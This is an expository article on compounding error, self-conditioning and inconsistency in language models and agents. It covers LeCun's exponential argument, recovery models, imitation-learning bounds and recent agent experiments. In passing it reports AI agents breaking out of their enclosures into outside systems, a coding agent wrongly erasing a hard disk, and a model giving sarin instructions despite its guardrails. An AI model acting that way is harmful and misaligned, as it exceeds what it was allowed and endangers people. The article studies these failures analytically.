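# Compounding error and internal incoherence in neural network systems

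## What is claimed and what the words mean

Compounding error occurs when a system's later steps build on its earlier mistakes, so its total error grows. Critics of artificial intelligence apply the idea to neural networks, especially the large language models behind chatbots, and also complain that these systems contradict themselves. Roughly, they argue that a neural network makes small mistakes, which accumulate as it works through a task, as its output passes to other models, and as later models learn from what earlier ones wrote. They also say that the system has no single coherent picture of its subject, and that safeguards fix none of these problems, so the system is brittle and unsafe.

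Suppose a company asks an AI system to price an order of 40,000 parts at $12 each, under a contract that grants a discount of 1.5 percent. The system misreads the discount as 15 percent but makes no other mistakes in the calculation, the form or the letter to the customer. The offer goes out at $408,000 instead of $472,800, and someone who checks only the arithmetic or the letter won't find the error.

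### The basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights, that turns an input such as text or an image into an output. In training, a program sets these values by running the network on many examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference. *Algorithm opacity*, a set of Rutgers University course notes, describes a consequence that particularly worries the critics: even the engineers who wrote the training algorithm cannot predict what the network will produce for a specific input, which makes its safety hard to check.

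A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the critics, explains that the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Such a model is autoregressive, meaning it produces its output one piece at a time, each conditioned on the pieces before it. The basic loop has no step for deleting a token, although the model can write a correction later.

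An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, using tools such as a search engine or a spreadsheet and reading the results before the next step. The pricing system above is an agent. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that divide a task and exchange messages or results.

A guardrail is a component or training measure meant to prevent harmful output or action whatever the rest of the system does. The word covers training that makes a model refuse certain requests, a hidden instruction at the start of every conversation, a second model that screens the output, and an ordinary program that blocks any payment above a limit. Much of the disagreement among the critics arises because they have different kinds of guardrail in mind.

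Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a failure as a departure from the behavior that people specified or expected, a fault as the cause of a failure, and an error as an incorrect value inside the system between the two. In the pricing case, the misreading is the fault, the figure 15 in the agent's notes is the error, and the offer that reaches the customer is the failure. A person or another part of the system has time to notice the error before it leads to the failure. Recovery is a return to a correct course after a mistake, either through the model's own correction or with outside feedback, and much of the dispute about compounding is over how often recovery happens.

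### The seven premises

The argument comes apart into seven premises, the last of which is also its conclusion. The pricing case, with some additions, can illustrate them.

1. **Errors multiply over steps.** Each step carries some chance of a mistake, the per-step error rate. A longer task offers more chances, and a single mistake can spoil the result.
2. **One error makes others likelier.** With 15 percent already in its notes, the agent takes a later clause that mentions 1.5 percent for a typing error.
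3. **Models pass errors to each other.** A second agent drafts the offer from the first agent's summary and never opens the contract.
4. **Model-made data spreads them.** The offer enters an archive, and next year's model learns from the archive what a normal discount is.
5. **Models contradict themselves.** A clerk asks the same model, in a separate conversation, what discount the contract grants, and it answers 1.5 percent.
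6. **Guardrails do not cure this.** A checking model confirms that the sums add up and the tone is courteous, and lets the offer through.
7. **So the systems are brittle and unsafe.**

Some of these premises could be true while others are false. Premises 1 and 2 sound alike, but they have opposite effects on one measure. For a given average number of mistakes, clustering leaves more runs free of mistakes and makes the other runs worse. Premise 5 is independent of the first four, since a model can contradict itself within one sentence, and a perfectly coherent model can still misread a figure and keep using it to the end of a long task. Premise 6 is probably the most important to the argument. If it is false, the first five show at most that a model is unreliable on its own, and its users can add safeguards around it. Premise 7 also requires an argument that the unreliable system is unsafe,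 because a system that often stops and reports a problem is unreliable without being dangerous.

### Who holds which part

No author seems to defend all seven. LeCun, the best-known critic, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) argues premise 1 for autoregressive language models: if every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the correct set, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length, and only a major redesign can fix this. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes the systems people run. LeCun repeated his criticism in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at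 NYU seminar*.

LeCun also lists inconsistency among the faults of language models, but his exponential argument does not depend on it. His position on safeguards is narrower than premise 6, because he does not object to neural networks or guardrails as such. According to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Chinese-language report of a 2026 interview, he calls language models inherently unsafe and regards the usual alignment training as a soft constraint that developers add afterwards, which makes dangerous output less likely but does not rule it out. The alternative in his slides also relies on learned neural networks, and its guardrails are built in as fixed objectives that the system must satisfy whenever it plans an action.

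LeCun also does not share the alarm that premise 7 suggests. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports his view of the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. He thinks the agents did what people had asked, their enclosures failed to contain them, and better design would have prevented all of it. This is consistent with "inherently unsafe", since an unsafe component in a sound enclosure need not cause harm. Still, the damage he cites in the interview is a coding agent wrongly erasing a hard disk, which falls short of a catastrophe.

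In *AI and World Models* (2026), Robert Worden of the Active Inference Institute makes the broadest claim, that large neural networks are intrinsically unreliable whatever their design. He argues that engineers trust a device because they have a theory of it that is simple enough to test, and the theory then covers the cases they did not try. For a neural network, the only theory is the list of its billions of weights. This argument does not depend on errors accumulating. Worden compares a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a vast table of unknown origin. Even if the program passes 120 tests, nobody can infer from them that it will pass the next. The comparison works only if a trained network is as patternless as such a table, which Worden asserts more than he demonstrates. He accepts something like premise 5, since he thinks a language model can switch its background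 assumptions mid-utterance. He rejects premise 6 in its general form because he thinks a provably safe outer guardrail could make the whole system safe.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the safety of critical computer systems, ask instead what would justify relying on a network at all. They use "assurance" to mean a justified claim that harmful behavior will be very rare, say no more than once in a million demands. Testing alone cannot support such a claim when the stakes are high, and they judge that the detailed understanding needed to supplement it is currently infeasible for machine learning. A network could therefore be safe without anyone being able to show it, which is a weaker conclusion than premise 7. But they add that current AI components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failures. They also describe accidents in which every component works as specified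 but the interaction between them causes harm. That resembles premise 3, except that no component has made a mistake to pass on. Like Worden, they rely on guards outside the network.

Premise 5 comes mostly from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He argues in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models lack world models, meaning stable, updatable internal representations of the things they deal with. LeCun and Manyika (2026) use the term more narrowly in *Learning Abstractions*, for a system that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an imagined action. Marcus reports that ChatGPT called the American actor Harry Shearer British, and says it may call him American on another day. It also correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but made that move in a game. These examples illustrate the premise,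 but they come from 2025 models and are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

Marcus links the missing world models to safety, and cites a model that explained how to make sarin gas although its hidden instructions forbade help with chemical weapons. That supports premise 6 for one kind of guardrail. He does not argue from accumulation. The models he describes play chess worse and make illegal moves as a game goes on, which looks like compounding error, but he attributes the decline to later positions being unfamiliar from the training data, unlike openings. Decline with length is therefore not enough to establish premise 1. Marcus also mentions one solid attempt to show a world model inside a network, a 2023 result on the board game Othello. He is skeptical of it, but if it holds, it also counts a little against Worden, because it would be a simple, testable description of part of what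 a network does.

*In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, comes closest to making the whole argument. It concludes that language models are not trustworthy because they amplify errors by feeding their own output back in, a small change in input can produce a large change in output, and training has absorbed much incorrect information from the web. But it does not discuss agents that hand work to one another, and it exempts neural networks used on their own to approximate smooth, bounded quantities, as in short-range weather forecasting. The exemption is probably too generous, because the theorem behind it establishes that a sufficiently accurate network exists, not that training will find it.

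Premises 2, 3 and 4 owe more to researchers who measured the effects one at a time than to any of these critics.

### Error, inconsistency and brittleness

The argument tends to treat frequent error, inconsistency and brittleness as one property. A system is inconsistent if it gives answers, or holds internal states, that cannot all be right. It is brittle if a small or irrelevant change in input or setting causes a large change in its performance. Each property can occur without the other two, as simple devices show.

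A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to every reading is always wrong, but its readings agree with each other and don't change when it is moved to another room. An owner who knows about the error can subtract it. A printed encyclopedia that gives a town 12,000 inhabitants in one article and 14,000 in another is inconsistent, but it may be right about nearly everything else, and its text stays the same however a reader words a question. A car-park camera is brittle if it reads 999 number plates in 1,000 correctly and never gives two readings for the same plate, but reports every plate as unreadable once the authorities thicken the lettering slightly.

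The only firm logical link between these properties is that a contradiction implies an error somewhere. Suppose a tester asks a system many questions twice, each question has one right answer, and the two answers disagree on a fraction d of the questions. At least one answer in each disagreeing pair is wrong, so the error rate over all the answers is at least d/2. If the answers disagree on 20 percent of the questions, for example, at least 10 percent of the answers are wrong. Errors don't imply contradictions, however, because a system can give the same wrong answer both times to every question, as with the scale.

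Brittleness is a difference between two error rates, which a single average can hide. A model whose accuracy falls from 95 percent to 60 when someone rephrases the questions is brittle. A model that scores 60 percent however people phrase them is not brittle, though it is poor and never does better than the first model. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun says that adding a string of random characters to the prompt, or swapping a few words for their equivalents in another language, can turn a good answer into nonsense. In LeCun and Manyika, he attributes such failures to the endless supply of unusual questions that no training set covers.

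A neural network can also be accurate but incoherent, so counting its errors may not reveal the incoherence. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a model that could give nearly perfect driving directions in New York City, although its internal map of the streets was wrong.

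## The argument that small errors multiply over many steps

LeCun's case against autoregressive models rests on one line of algebra. Let e be the probability that a single step, such as the choice of one token, takes the output outside the set of correct answers. The first step is then right with probability 1 − e. If the second step has the same chance of failing whatever happened before it, both are right with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and every further step multiplies the result by 1 − e again. If no later step can repair a mistake, the answer is correct only when all n steps are, so

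P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, a 100-step answer is correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 1,000 steps, the probability is about 1 in 23,000.

In LeCun's argument, the chance of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially with length. The chance of failure grows almost in proportion to length at first (9.6 percent at 10 steps, with a 1 percent error rate per step) and then levels off towards certainty. LeCun is therefore speaking loosely when he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that the probability of a nonsensical answer increases exponentially with length.

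Accounts differ on where LeCun first made the argument. Miranda credits a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, but points to no passage in it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) cites LeCun's slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University, one of which is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". March 2023 is therefore the safer date.

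Since then he has kept the formula but become more open about its assumption that errors are independent. The Harvard slides of March 2024 give the formula without any conditions. In the podcast interview that month he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", and by September 2025 the slide, as PPC Land quotes it, included the words "assuming independence of errors". Neither slide includes the more important condition, that no later step repairs a mistake.

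His statements from 2026 have a different emphasis. LeCun begins *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University, by asking why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he told a conference in June that building better language models could be one path forward, but "kind of a slow way". TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) reports that he expects no "generalized reliable agentic systems" until developers base them on world models. Calling an approach slow is a much weaker criticism than calling it doomed, though his remark about agents keeps a good part of the original claim.

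### Uneven and linked errors

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors are permanent.

The assumption that every step has the same error rate is false for real text, since some tokens are much harder to get right than others. But for a fixed average error rate, spreading the risk unevenly over the steps of a run can only lower the chance that all of them succeed. Suppose that 10 steps out of 100 each fail with probability 10 percent and the other 90 never fail. The average error rate is 1 percent, and the chance of a correct run is 0.9^10, or 35 percent, slightly below the 37 percent for a run in which every step has a 1 percent error rate.

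The error rate can also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, looking up and adding one number per turn. Without reasoning before each answer, the best of the smaller models they tested was nearly perfect on the first addition, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. By LeCun's formula, a model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent would take 69 turns to reach that point. The formula was too optimistic here because accuracy fell along the way, partly through self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

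When errors aren't independent, long runs can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine tasks in ten but fails at 10 percent of the steps on the tenth. Its average error rate is again 1 percent, but about 90 percent of its 100-step runs are flawless. Using an average error rate from many different tasks in the formula therefore tends to underestimate how often long runs succeed. The size of the underestimate depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty for that model, which a single average doesn't show.

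### The two-rate model

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose a replacement for the formula. They divide tokens into two kinds. Key tokens are those whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. Grammar and the surrounding text largely determine the rest, and the error rate on these should approach zero as context builds up. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, with error rate e_key, and the others have error rate e_non, then

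P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

The main evidence for the division is a study by Fang and colleagues, which compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one. Only about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on the long context. Lower loss on those tokens went with higher scores on long-context tasks, with a correlation of about −0.96. Loss on the other 91 percent had almost no relation to the scores.

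As the 10-in-100 example showed, concentrating risk in a few tokens doesn't by itself make long answers safer. What matters is how fast the number of key tokens grows. Suppose that an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 90 key tokens, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and that the other tokens never fail. The answer is correct with probability 40 percent. Longer answers then fare very differently depending on how k grows:

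| Growth of k with length | Correct at 10,000 tokens | Correct at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 30% | 22% |
| No growth beyond 90 | 40% | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than length, and perhaps stops growing, because even a book-length argument requires a limited number of critical decisions. But the 9 percent figure is a share of the text. If that share stays the same in longer texts, k grows in proportion to length, and the decay is still exponential, as in LeCun's argument, but at a lower rate. Arbuzov and colleagues describe the share as "small and stable", which is hard to reconcile with their hypothesis.

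The paper cites one result as evidence that k stops growing, in which a method discards 99 percent of the stored context and loses less than 1.5 percent in accuracy. This shows how little of the earlier text a model needs to keep, but it doesn't show that k stops growing, because a model could need very little of the past and still face a new decision in every paragraph.

When a model answers the same math problem several times and the system takes the most common answer, accuracy on a set of school problems rises by 17.9 percentage points. An account with uniform errors can explain this gain, contrary to the paper's claim. If each attempt is right 37 percent of the time and the wrong answers are spread across many values, the right answer is still the most common one. Voting avoids the exponential decline in accuracy for tasks with a short final answer, but it doesn't refute the formula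 for a single run.

Arbuzov and colleagues call the framework "a synthesis, not a derivation". Nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the milder decay curves are argued from supporting evidence rather than fitted to data. The framework is probably most useful for showing what to measure. It also keeps LeCun's harshest condition, because its formula has no term for a mistake that the model later corrects.

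### What recovery changes

An early reply to LeCun disputed the assumption that every error is permanent. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* (2023), the writer Gwern pointed out that a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, detect the mistake and revise it. The probability of error then rises and falls again, which the assumption rules out.

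Miranda proposes a simple model with recovery, in which a run is either on course or off course and can move both ways. Suppose that a run on course leaves it with probability 1 percent at each step, and a run off course returns with probability 20 percent. In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If x is the chance of being on course, then

0.01 × x = 0.20 × (1 − x), so x = 0.20 / 0.21 ≈ 95 percent

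On average, the run stays on course for 100 steps and then spends 5 steps off it. The chance of being on course starts at 100 percent and comes within 0.05 percentage points of its long-run value after about 20 steps, after which the length of the run makes practically no difference to it.

The chance that a run has made no mistakes falls as LeCun describes. After 1,000 steps, only 1 run in 23,000 has made none, yet about 95 percent of runs are on course. This is because a typical run has made nine or ten mistakes by then and has usually recovered from all of them.

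Which figure matters depends on the task. For an agent that edits code until the tests pass, only the final state matters, and false starts only waste time. An agent that transfers money must avoid errors throughout, because detecting a payment to the wrong account doesn't reverse it. Many tasks change from one kind to the other partway through. In the pricing example, the agent can correct the misread discount without harm until the offer goes out to the customer.

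Most long tasks probably contain both repairable and irreparable mistakes. If 1 in 20 of the mistakes in the example is irreparable, the chance of having avoided all of those is about 62 percent after 1,000 steps and below 1 percent after 10,000. The chance again decays exponentially, but at an effective rate of about 0.05 percent per step instead of 1 percent. So LeCun's formula holds if e stands only for irreparable errors. His definition permits this reading, since an answer that contains a slip and then its correction could count as correct. But then counting the mistakes visible in a model's output does not give e, and a figure like 1 percent is unsupported. If a model writes working programs of 10,000 tokens half the time, its rate of irreparable errors on such programs can be at most about 1 in 14,000 tokens.

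An outside check can raise the recovery rate a lot. Miranda has in mind a verifier such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, which rejects a bad step so that the model can try again. Under generous assumptions, where each step fails 1 percent of the time, the verifier catches every failure, and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, only 1 step in 10,000 fails twice. A run of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 90 percent of the time. Miranda hypothesizes that the mathematical model with recovery fits measured success rates better than LeCun's formula does, and plans to test this.

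Another participant in the 2023 discussion, Razied, defended the exponential without assuming that mistakes are permanent. Razied argued that if a model chooses tokens even slightly differently from human writers, it ends up in situations its training data didn't cover. By a standard result in information theory, as the model's text gets longer, the probability that people would have written it shrinks exponentially relative to that of typical human text. The post's author replied that a text can be very unlike anything people would have written and still make sense, which seems right. The mathematical claim also has exceptions, because a system that always picks the most likely token can write text that is more predictable than human writing.

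LeCun's alternative also needs a way to recover from errors. In his slides, the planner applies the same world model at each successive time step, so an error in one predicted state feeds into the next prediction, and by his own reasoning errors can compound. His answer in the podcast interview, for someone traveling from New York to Paris, is to start acting and replan along the way, because nobody can know in advance how long it will take to catch a taxi. An agent built on a language model can also use feedback to recover when it reads the result of each action. The argument therefore applies more to systems that run without feedback than to autoregressive models as such.

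LeCun's redesign also relies on energy-based models, which score a complete answer instead of committing to one token at a time. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) explains why this makes probabilities hard to compute. An autoregressive model turns its scores into probabilities by summing over its vocabulary at each step. An energy-based model would have to sum over every possible sequence, and there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. It can compare two finished answers without that sum, but it still needs a way to find good candidates.

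### The horizon formula

The formula also has a more hopeful use. Instead of fixing the length and asking for the chance of success, one can fix the chance of success and ask for the length. Let p be the accuracy of a single step and s the success rate that a user requires. The longest run that meets the requirement has p^H = s. Taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

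Sinha and colleagues derive this under the same assumptions as LeCun, which they say they use only for illustration. At a 50 percent success rate, a model that is 99 percent accurate per step has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9 percent accurate has a horizon of about 693. The second model would score less than one point higher on a single-step test but could complete tasks about ten times as long.

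| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps | 100 steps |

For any model, the horizon at 99 percent success is about 69 times shorter than the horizon at 50 percent. The task length that a developer advertises therefore depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it.

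For a small error rate e, the horizon is nearly proportional to 1/e, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Razied and Sinha and colleagues draw opposite lessons from this. Razied calls halving the error rate a "truly outstanding feat" that "merely doubles" the length of coherent output. Sinha and colleagues observe that going from 1 percent errors to 0.5 and then to 0.25 looks like a slowdown on short tests, because each improvement is half the size of the last, but the horizon doubles each time. If developers can keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, which the algebra doesn't establish, the horizon will grow exponentially over time.

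How long a task a model can eventually complete depends on whether its error rate has a floor. If one step in 1,000 requires something that training can't teach, the horizon at 50 percent success never exceeds 693 steps, however much the model improves on the other steps. One reason to expect a floor is LeCun's point that no training set covers the endless supply of unusual questions. He gave the same answer when Fridman suggested that the truth might exert a kind of gravitational pull on a model. But this has little to do with length, since a model would fail on such a question even if the answer were short.

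Miranda offers the opposite hypothesis, that the leading laboratories have used more data, computing power and training to lower the error rate, e, until the usable horizon of roughly 1/e tokens exceeds what most users need. The evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to watch nearly every step a model took, whereas in 2026 agents routinely complete many-step tasks. Better recovery from errors would have produced the same change, so success on longer tasks is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

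## How one error makes the next more likely

LeCun's formula uses the same chance of error at every step, whatever came before it. Premise 2 adds that a mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Robotics researchers had a theory of this effect years before large language models existed, and much of it also applies to text.

### Learning only from good driving

Suppose an engineer trains a network to steer a car using recordings of a careful driver. In behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the network learns to predict what the driver did in each recorded situation. The driver never leaves the lane, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back into it. Sooner or later the network steers a little too far to the right. The camera image no longer resembles the training data, so the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further out.

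In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how much these errors can compound. Let ε be the network's per-step error rate in the situations that the expert's driving leads to, and let T be the number of steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the network is in the same situations as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε.
2. After that mistake, the error rate ε no longer applies. In the worst case, every remaining step is wrong.
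3. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to T mistakes in all, one at step 2 leads to T − 1, and so on down to 1.
4. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

Doubling the task's length roughly quadruples this limit. Ross and Bagnell state it as εT², which also holds when the error rate varies from step to step but averages ε.

With an error rate of 0.1 percent over 100 steps, the limit in step 4 is about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps. Some tasks come close to this limit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example whose formula gives 4.7 mistakes at 100 steps and about 18 at 200.

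Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The engineer trains the network on the expert's recordings and then lets it drive. The expert gives the right action for every situation the network gets into, including those on the verge. The engineer adds these answers to the data, retrains the network and repeats the procedure.

The limit then becomes roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the network's own situations and u is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and mistakes grow only in proportion to length. If a wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns. DAgger therefore guarantees slower growth only when mistakes can be repaired quickly.

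Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A controller trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the controller never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a Mario trained by behavior cloning often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and the data never covered what to do right next to one.

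### When plain imitation is enough

The quadratic limit is a worst case, and later work found conditions under which behavior cloning avoids it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes training with the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models. The less probability the network gave to the expert's actual choice, the higher the loss. Summed over a run, the loss measures how much probability the network assigns to the whole run, so minimizing it fits the network to entire runs, not just isolated steps.

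The gap between a network and the expert it imitates provably need not grow with the length of a run if three conditions hold. The same network must handle every step, it must be able to represent the expert's behavior exactly, and the score for a run must stay on a fixed scale, such as right or wrong. In a simulated walking task, the gap stayed level as runs got longer, and in an Atari game it shrank slightly. For generated text, the gap was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut.

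The second condition is doubtful for language models, since a network of limited size probably cannot represent all the text on the internet exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where the condition fails. Suppose the best available network differs from the source of the text by a small amount, measured as a squared distance between probability distributions. Next-token training can produce a network whose squared distance from the source is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the text. No training objective that simply adds up a loss for each token can guarantee a better factor. Better methods exist in principle, but for one simple class of models the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can do much better, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

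Rohatgi and colleagues cite LeCun among those who suspect that compounding is a fundamental limitation, and their result partly supports him. But the error grows in proportion to length, starting from the mismatch of the best available network. If that mismatch, measured as a squared distance, is one in a million, even this worst case becomes serious only for texts approaching a million tokens.

Compounding error can be much worse for robots, because a steering angle is always slightly off, whereas a model choosing among tokens can pick exactly the one the expert would have picked. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that an imitator's error when acting on its own can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system,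 where disturbances die out, as long as the imitator is a smooth function of the current situation without elaborate randomness. The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations do not distinguish. A correction that stabilizes one destabilizes the other, so the learner may choose the wrong correction. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from the expert's data alone can rule out this exponential growth.

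Two practices that roboticists already use offer ways around this result. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that each prevents errors from growing exponentially in its own setting. In action chunking, the robot carries out a short sequence of actions before it reads its sensors again. In a stable system, disturbances die out during the sequence, whereas an imperfect controller that reacts at every instant can keep feeding its own errors back. The other practice adds random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the data include small deviations and the expert's corrections. Neither practice requires querying an expert repeatedly, as DAgger does.

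### Exposure bias

During ordinary training, a language model predicts each token from the true text before it, but in use it continues from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and the car on the verge has the same problem. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that standard language model training is a form of behavior cloning, so the quadratic limit applies.

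Researchers measured how error accumulates in practice by having a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, continue 50-token Wikipedia passages to as many as 512 tokens. They used another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, as a stand-in for the true source of the text, and compared the probabilities the two models gave each next token. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. The usual test score for language models did not capture this growth because it averages the error per step over true text.

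In contrast, an earlier study, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), found that models lost some quality when they continued from their own output, but that the loss did not grow with the length of that output and the models tended to return to reasonable text by themselves. Differences in measurement may partly explain the disagreement. The fine-tuned GPT-2 had also trained on normal text, so its probabilities may be unreliable once the output becomes strange. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and neither tested them on a task with a right answer.

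### The running-total experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task to require no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives the model a word, and the model must add that word's number to the total. The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which answered without writing out any reasoning. Qwen3-32B did best, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns.

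The accuracy of individual turns also fell. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes could not lower later scores through arithmetic alone. The two remaining explanations were the growing length of the context and the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start because of the history's length. Self-conditioning lowered it further as they increased the share of errors while keeping the number of turns the same.

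Larger models were more accurate over long runs. Those with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of planted errors rose. This makes sense if self-conditioning comes from the training objective. A model that has learned to continue a text as it began will tend to follow a series of wrong sums with another wrong sum, and a larger model is better at picking up such patterns.

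The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, in which they reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This mode comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Training may favor success at the task over likely continuations of the text, or deleting earlier reasoning from the context may let the model approach each turn afresh. They did not separate the two effects. Ordinary models also did better when the context held only the last few turns, which supports the second explanation. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers had mixed results, because the checking used up context and sometimes introduced new errors.

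They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while the models tested without written reasoning managed six at most. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 additions. These results are from 2025, and models from late 2026 can probably do much longer sums.

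Other experiments suggest that models often copy earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions into the context. More than 75 percent of the models' wrong choices then repeated a mistake already there, and the models became more confident. Copying can't fully explain the running-total result, because the correct total changes from turn to turn.

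*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small models that write code also tend to produce a nearly identical program when they have access to their failed one. Starting again without it usually worked better. Having the model first explain why the program had failed weakened this tendency, but this approach still did 6.1 percentage points worse than a fresh start for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, and only matched a fresh start for one with 7 billion.

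### Mistakes that change the world

These results suggest that deleting mistakes from an agent's history may help in tasks like the running total, where errors affect nothing outside the task. But if the pricing agent has already sent its offer, deleting the 15 percent from its notes does not recall the offer, and it removes the evidence that something needs correcting.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They took 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid and saved the exact state of the task. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that state with differently edited histories. Finally, they looked at the next few entries that still needed a correct value and counted how many got one.

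| What the history contained | Entries set correctly |
|---|---|
| The mistake, plus a note without useful content | 51% |
| The mistake, plus a truthful note with the correct value | 66% |
| The mistake, otherwise unedited | 50% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The false record contained the right answer and no visible mistake, but agents did worse with it than with no edit. A second test, on simulated everyday apps, varied whether a change to a database had taken effect. When the change had not taken effect, agents completed 28 percent of tasks if a message reported success and 45 percent if it reported failure. When it had, they completed 49 percent with the success message and 38 percent with the failure message.

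This is consistent with the finding on self-conditioning, since nearly all of these agents took over from a different model and were not reading their own mistakes. It also shows that a recorded mistake can be useful information. An agent probably does best when its history clearly labels the mistake as a mistake.

### How often agents recover

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operated websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate was 55 percent on tasks that included desktop work, with three models, and 33 percent on web-only tasks, with GPT-5.

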